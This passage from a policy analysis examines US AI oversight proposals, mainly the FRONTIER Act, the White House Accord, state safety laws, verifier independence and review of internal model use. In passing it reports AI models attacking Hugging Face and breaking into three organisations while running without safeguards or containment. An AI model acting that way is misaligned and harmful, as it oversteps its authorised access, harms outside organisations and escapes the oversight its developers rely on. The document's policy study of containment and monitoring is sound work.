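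The White House Accord sets deadlines but is not legally binding. By 31 December the six companies that signed it are to set up an internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for monitoring whether models access systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance, CNA reports. These steps could help a conscientious company. But each company hires its own auditor and appoints the committee that reviews it, and an outsider who finds a broken promise can complain but cannot enforce it.

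### State laws and the fight over pre-emption

States have moved faster than Congress. Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would override state frontier safety laws such as Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits or incident reports. The public could then have less outside review than before, especially during the roughly 18 months before federal verifiers started work.

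Two California proposals deal with the reviewers themselves. As proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. That protection would have given developers a reason to volunteer, but it could have left injured people worse off if a certificate was too easy to get. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and would have let the public report auditors' misconduct. This could have made audits required by other laws more trustworthy, though the bill itself would not have required developers to hire an auditor.

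Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that would let stronger state laws survive, but she hadn't released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

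Technology companies understandably complain about conflicting state rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued on a panel that the costs fall hardest on smaller businesses (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His argument is less persuasive for frontier safety rules that apply only to a few very large developers, which can afford to follow the strictest one. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections, which would make many of the differences between states irrelevant.

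None of the federal bills appears to have left committee by early December. Any that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what AI legislation they will pursue.

### What happens after a failed test

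Bogen studied bias in Facebook's advertising from outside the company and later led work on responsible AI at its parent, Meta. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She pointed to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation, which have relied on them for far longer.

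Under the FRONTIER Act, when a verifier recommends a fix, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. The verifier then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough, and the government receives the opinion. A developer that refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $1 million a day. But the bill leaves it to later regulations to decide when a developer must make the fix, and the power to suspend a model applies only when a catastrophe is imminent. A verifier could therefore object repeatedly to a serious fault that might cause harm next year without the developer having to fix it.

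Fathom (2026), a non-profit that welcomed the bill and has long promoted licensed verifiers, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early. The government could, for example, set a deadline for a fix, restrict one risky feature, or bar wider internal use until the verifier approves. These steps would also reduce the harm from a false alarm.

In a September paper for CDT, Bogen and her co-authors warned about capture and "regulatory moats". Capture happens when reviewers or regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to check. It is a real danger under the FRONTIER Act because so few developers would need a verifier. If a verifier has eight possible clients and two account for most of its income, offending either would put much of that income at risk. The bill would require verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the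 AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office would report on that independence every year. The government would protect it better by assigning the verifiers and paying them from a fee shared by all the developers, so that a verifier couldn't lose a client over a harsh report.

Requiring outside review by law could create a regulatory moat, which protects established companies because newcomers can't afford to comply. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act makes this worry reasonable. But the bill requires a verifier only if, among other conditions, a developer has more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, so a start-up would avoid that cost. A moat could still form if governments and large customers demanded a verifier's approval before buying a model. Smaller developers should therefore be able to volunteer for a cheaper version of the review.

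CDT also observed that industry proposals mostly deal with catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. The FRONTIER Act has this gap because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A verifier would therefore have no duty to examine whether a model makes mass surveillance cheaper. A verifier with a narrow task is easier to hold to account, but someone else then has to examine the government's own uses.

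### Whether release should trigger a review

A rule that applies only when a company releases a model does not cover what can go wrong before then. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began in an internal test. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors".

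Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, made a similar argument to reporters in September. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports Chan's view that models used inside the labs may not have had much safety testing and often run without safeguards. He thought this was "potentially a factor" in recent incidents, and suspected that the tests companies publish don't represent how they use their models.

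Chan didn't name a case, but both companies have confirmed part of his account. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said its models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they broke into three organisations. Testing a model with its safeguards off can be good practice, but it was a mistake to do so without an environment that could contain the model. A reviewer of internal use should look mainly at containment and monitoring, and check whether staff and automated agents use the same unprotected model for ordinary work.

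Some lawmakers have responded to the attack with bills that don't cover the circumstances that produced it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Their bill would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems. But it covers only systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack started inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model, and either fact would probably have excluded it. The American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk describes it, also ties review to deployment.

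The FRONTIER Act handles internal use much better. Verifiers would have to assess the risks of internal use, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend it. Large developers would normally send the government a summary of those risks every three months. Any frontier developer would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, even if the model had only been used internally. This rule would apparently have covered the Hugging Face attack, although the attack killed nobody and may have caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

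A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would let federal evaluators ask developers how much of their AI research runs without human review. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that participation would remain voluntary. Companies could therefore decline to answer, including those whose answers would be the most worrying.

The practical objection to reviewing internal use is that developers constantly produce experimental models, and nobody could review them all. A law therefore needs a recognisable starting point, and a reasonable one would be the day a new model is first allowed to act on the developer's ordinary internal systems or staff outside the testing team can first use it. A small research model would rarely reach that point, while Mythos Preview apparently reached it on 24 February. Starting then would also give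 reviewers weeks to work before release. However, they would have to examine huge quantities of internal logs, and Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to read the agents' records "super, super unreliable".

### What civil-society experts would get

Most of these rules create work for auditors or government agencies. The American AI Security Act gives the task to the NSA, and MeriTalk's account mentions no role for public-interest reviewers. The Accord gives it to an auditor, which could be a non-profit or an accounting firm. Under the EU Code, a developer may appoint a civil-society evaluator but doesn't have to. AB 1405 would have given the public a small role by letting anyone report a bad auditor.

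The FRONTIER Act would give civil-society experts more ways to take part. The government would have to publish draft regulations and accept comments from anyone, which it hasn't done with the August framework. It would also have to set up procedures for expert panels that advise on granting and revoking licences, and a panel on biological risk could include someone from a think tank. A non-profit such as METR could apply to become a verifier, and a smaller body such as SecureBio could do part of an assessment as a subcontractor, under the same confidentiality rules. Members of the public could report safety incidents confidentially.

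These openings are limited. The bill reserves no panel seats for civil society. Officials must review incident reports from developers, but only "may" review those from the public. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of each assessment within 30 days, which would give outside analysts far more information than most system cards do. But only certain federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask for a review of the redactions, so a think tank that thought a developer had redacted too much would have to persuade one of them to act. The bill also exempts the assessments the government holds from the Freedom of Information Act.

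A few changes would give public-interest reviewers a role that doesn't depend on a developer or an official choosing them. The bill could let registered organisations challenge redactions directly. It could also let them submit evidence that a model is dangerous and ask for an extra assessment, and require officials to give written reasons if they refuse. Officials would still decide, and registration would help them deal with frivolous requests. An organisation that had never had access to an unreleased model could then use a flaw in a published report to get somebody with access to look again.
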